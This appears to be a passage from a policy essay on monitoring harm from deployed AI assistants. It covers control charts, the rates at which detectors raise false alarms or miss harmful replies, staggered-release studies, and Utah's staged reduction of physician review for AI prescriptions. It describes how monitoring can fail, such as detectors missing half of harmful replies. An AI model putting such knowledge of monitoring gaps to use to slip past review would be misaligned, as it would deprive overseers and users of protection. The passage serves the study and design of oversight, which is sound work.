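A serious weakness of the chart is that a count can fall within the band and still be far above the limit. The limit derived earlier for these messages was one harmful reply in 3,650, or about one in each week's sample, but even the best week on the chart has 36. A manager who looked only at the band would call that week normal, although the assistant was failing more than 30 times as often as the limit allows. The company should therefore draw the limit on the same chart and treat any count clearly above it as a breach, however steady the count has been.

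A moving baseline is worse than a fixed one because it can hide a gradual rise in harm. If harm rises by 2% a month, it doubles in three years, but a company that recalculates its baseline every quarter may never see a week that looks abnormal. Gomez and colleagues warn that developers will set their own baselines by default. A fixed baseline would expose the rise. The company could lower the baseline as the assistant improves but couldn't raise it without publishing a reason.

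One chart for all users can also hide a rise among a few of them. Developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental health risk, as Gomez and colleagues point out, but these classifications do not affect an incident's severity rating. A company could use them to keep separate charts for minors and for people in crisis.

### Finding 27 replies among 200 million

Suppose the company improves the assistant until it just meets its overall limit of one harmful reply in 7.3 million messages. It now has to find very few harmful replies in a day's traffic, with an automated detector that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000:

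- harmful replies: 200,000,000 ÷ 7,300,000 ≈ 27
- false alarms: 200,000,000 × 0.001 = 200,000

Even if the detector catches every harmful reply, only about one flag in 7,300 is correct. At a minute per flag, checking them all would take more than 400 people working eight hours a day.

A second detector would help if it made different mistakes from the first. If it also wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the replies it received, only about 200 false alarms would remain, and one person could check them in half a day. More would remain if the two detectors made some of the same mistakes, as detectors used in sequence often do.

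The company can estimate the rate of harmful replies from a sample. If reviewers read a random 2,000 of the 200,000 flags each day, they would find about eight harmful replies a month at the limit, and about 300 at the assistant's present rate. A small team could therefore easily expose the present problem. Smaller breaches are harder to spot. If the assistant were at twice its limit, reviewers would find about 16 harmful replies a month, but even if it were exactly at its limit, they would find 14 or more about one month in 25.

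Searching only where harm is likely makes detection easier, as it does in tests before release, but misses harm elsewhere. Among the 100,000 daily messages that show signs of suicidal thoughts, the same detector would raise only about 100 false alarms.

Missed cases are more dangerous than false alarms because nobody sees them. If the detector misses half the harmful replies, an assistant that produces them at twice the limit will appear to be exactly at the limit. Reading unflagged replies at random would hardly ever reveal the error because so few of them are harmful. One remedy is to mix known harmful replies into the detector's input and count how many it catches, although planted examples may be easier to recognise than real ones.

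### Linking replies to injuries

Many existing measures provide little information about the people affected. Rismani and colleagues reviewed 791 measures and found little documentation of how the measures related to harm that users experienced. Of the 791, 57% assessed the model, 43% its output, and only 25% how users interacted with it (some measures fell into more than one group).

Drug safety offers a model for filling this gap. Trials before approval are usually too small to reveal rare side effects, so regulators collect reports from doctors and patients once a drug is on sale and look for reactions that are reported unusually often with one drug. The reports alone can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported, but researchers can use them to choose which reactions to investigate. They can then compare the health records of people who took the drug with those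 of similar people who didn't.

An equivalent for AI could start with a form for doctors to report that a chatbot may have been involved in a patient's delusion or overdose. Complaints from users would add to this, although users won't report harm they don't notice.

A *staggered release* can then provide the comparison group. Companies often give an update to some users before others. If they choose the first users at random, researchers can compare injuries between those users and the ones still waiting, without giving anyone a worse assistant than they already had.

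The choice of outcome largely determines whether such a comparison works. Suppose half of the invented assistant's users get the improved version a year before the others. It cuts the injuries that the assistant causes by a factor of 37, but one user in 100 suffers a serious injury from other causes each year. A narrower comparison looks only at overdoses among 200,000 users who asked about a drug dose. Assume that 200 of them would overdose in a year anyway and that the old version adds 100:

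| Outcome over one year | Old version | Improved version | Gap that chance could easily produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any serious injury, 5 million users in each group | 50,182 | 50,005 | About 620 |
| Overdose, 100,000 users in each group | 150 | 101 | About 31 |

The first comparison can't detect the improvement even with 10 million users, because there are too many other injuries. The second can detect it with 200,000 users.

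The result would also test the assumption behind the limit. If harmful replies fell by a factor of 37 but overdoses fell only from 150 to 145, either most of the overdoses had other causes or the reviewers were labelling the wrong replies as harmful. A stricter limit on the same replies would then protect few people. If overdoses fell as expected, the company would have a measured ratio of harmful replies to injuries instead of a guess.

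Existing research covers parts of such a study. The trial of flattering chatbots by Ibrahim and colleagues linked the style of a chatbot's replies to people's satisfaction with their friends, but it compared whole styles and did not estimate how many harmful replies do damage. The study of the mental-health chatbot Ash estimated how often it missed a crisis in real use. To validate a limit, a study would need to measure both the rate of harmful replies and the outcomes for the same users.

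Linking conversations to health records also seriously intrudes on users' privacy. Users could agree to it in advance, and an independent body could match the records so that the company never sees a diagnosis and the hospital never sees a chat. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, but randomly assigning the volunteers would still allow a fair comparison among them.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

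Utah is testing how to reduce human checks on a medical AI in stages. On October 5, 2026, the company Nolla Health began offering AI-issued prescriptions for mild and moderate acne to adults in the state. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), patients scan their faces and enter their medical history. The software scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels.

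In Utah's pilot of AI-issued prescriptions, a physician reviews every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. From then until about the 500th patient, the AI sends each prescription and a physician reviews it afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes weekly samples, while HealthDay and the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* report a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions.

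Suppose the reviewers find no errors at all. By the rule of three, this is what the cases would show:

| Error-free cases | Highest plausible error rate | Errors that rate would mean among 10,000 patients | Chance of having seen an error that affects 1 patient in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 | 10% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 | 39% |

One hundred cases can therefore reveal a badly broken system but not a rare, dangerous mistake. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser said the company had already tested more than 10,000 cases and described the pilot as a chance to "do it live". Live testing is a sensible use of the first 100 patients because it can expose problems with photos, pharmacies or follow-up that old cases can't.

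The state lets the AI move to lighter review only if physicians agree with at least 95% of its decisions. Five disagreements in 100 cases would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 2% to 11%. The AI must also never have missed a "hard stop", a rule that blocks a prescription, for instance because the patient is pregnant. But if ten of the first 100 patients should have triggered a hard stop, catching all ten would still be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 26%.

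For acne cream, 500 cases may be enough evidence. HealthDay reports that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and Utah excludes stronger drugs such as isotretinoin. The policy office says it demands more evidence as the harm from a wrong answer grows. Regulators must be told of a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the company must then return to full human review. The same 500 cases would be almost useless as evidence for an assistant that answers people in a suicidal crisis. The head of the American Medical Association objects even to the acne pilot, because he doubts that AI practising alone can meet the standards expected of doctors.

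An older pilot in Utah, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, shows that agreement between physicians and an AI is hard to interpret. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew during the first five months. When one physician wanted more information, a second usually thought the renewal was fine. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with one another. The 9% disagreement rate therefore can't be treated as an error rate, and any system would struggle to meet a benchmark set well above the rate at which physicians agree with one another.

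The refill pilot originally let the AI qualify for lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. It now requires 250 within each group of medications, so prescriptions in a common group no longer count toward lighter review for a rarely used one. An assistant's developer could likewise require a minimum number of cases for each language or age group.

Agreement still measures the prescriptions, not what happened to the patients. The acne pilot has an advantage over most chatbots here because patients check in every week and Nolla's monthly reports to the state include outcomes. But acne can improve without treatment, so to learn whether the AI treats it as well as a dermatologist, the state would also need results from similar patients who saw a dermatologist.

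### Who holds the data and what they disclose

Utah's policy office says that it verifies the key figures in companies' monthly reports and that independent auditors examine records of the AI's decisions, with patients' identities removed. But developers of general-purpose assistants keep most of the data on them and choose what to publish.

Much of what companies publish is counts, without the amount of use that produced them. According to its *Trust & transparency* page, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. That number could reflect a lot of abuse, good detection or a lot of users. The page doesn't give the number of messages or images, so readers can't calculate a rate from it.

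OpenAI announced a "community safety report" at the end of October 2026 but has not published one yet. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that the first is due in early 2027, with updates every six months. OpenAI disclosed that it referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement between July and September, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, criticises the figure for lacking a baseline.

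An earlier figure shows why such counts can mislead. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, says that OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year. Two hundred in a quarter is about 27 times the upper end of that range. Users probably did not become that much more dangerous, and OpenAI said it had strengthened its protocols after a user it had not reported allegedly killed eight people in February 2026. A rise in referrals can therefore mean that a company has become more careful, and a tolerance based on referrals alone might flag that improvement as a problem.

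OpenAI has published some exposure data separately from the safety report. Its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, from early October, put the average at under 15 minutes a day, according to Income Magazine's *OpenAI restricţionează informaţiile despre arme oferite adolescenţilor prin ChatGPT*. To reveal a harm rate, the safety report would have to give the number of harmful replies OpenAI found alongside the number of messages it searched, its definition of harm, and the share of harmful replies its detectors miss. The same figures for minors would show parents whether the rate is high among children even if it is low overall.

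No single company can supply everything that monitoring needs. Gomez and colleagues expect that developers will need to pool their data to get reliable baselines. But intelligence analysts, journalists and outside auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns in the paper's stress test, and the developers' own records, even pooled, would not have shown the pattern.

### When to revise a limit

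A company should recalculate its limit whenever an input changes. For example, if follow-up showed that harmful replies cause injuries twice as often as assumed, and people also began sending twice as many messages, the limit would tighten from one in 7.3 million to one in 29.2 million.

Evidence can also justify a looser limit. But a looser limit saves the company money, so the company shouldn't make that decision alone. Difficulty in meeting the limit is not a reason to change it. Utah lets companies propose safety benchmarks, but its policy office and the relevant regulator have to approve them. An AI that misses its benchmark stays under closer review until it meets the benchmark.

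Sometimes the limit is set at the right level, but the system is allowed to handle cases it shouldn't. Utah removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the refill pilot and let the rest continue. Similarly, a developer could stop an assistant from answering one type of dosing question and leave the limit for other medical answers unchanged.

A major update to the model calls for a new baseline and a period of closer review, because the old error rates may no longer apply and new kinds of failure can appear. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how monitored internal use of a model exposed failures that the company's tests had not caught. In response, the company paused access, built new tests from those failures and then restored limited access. A detector trained on known harms could miss such failures indefinitely, so reviewers also need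 to read some ordinary conversations without a list of what to look for.
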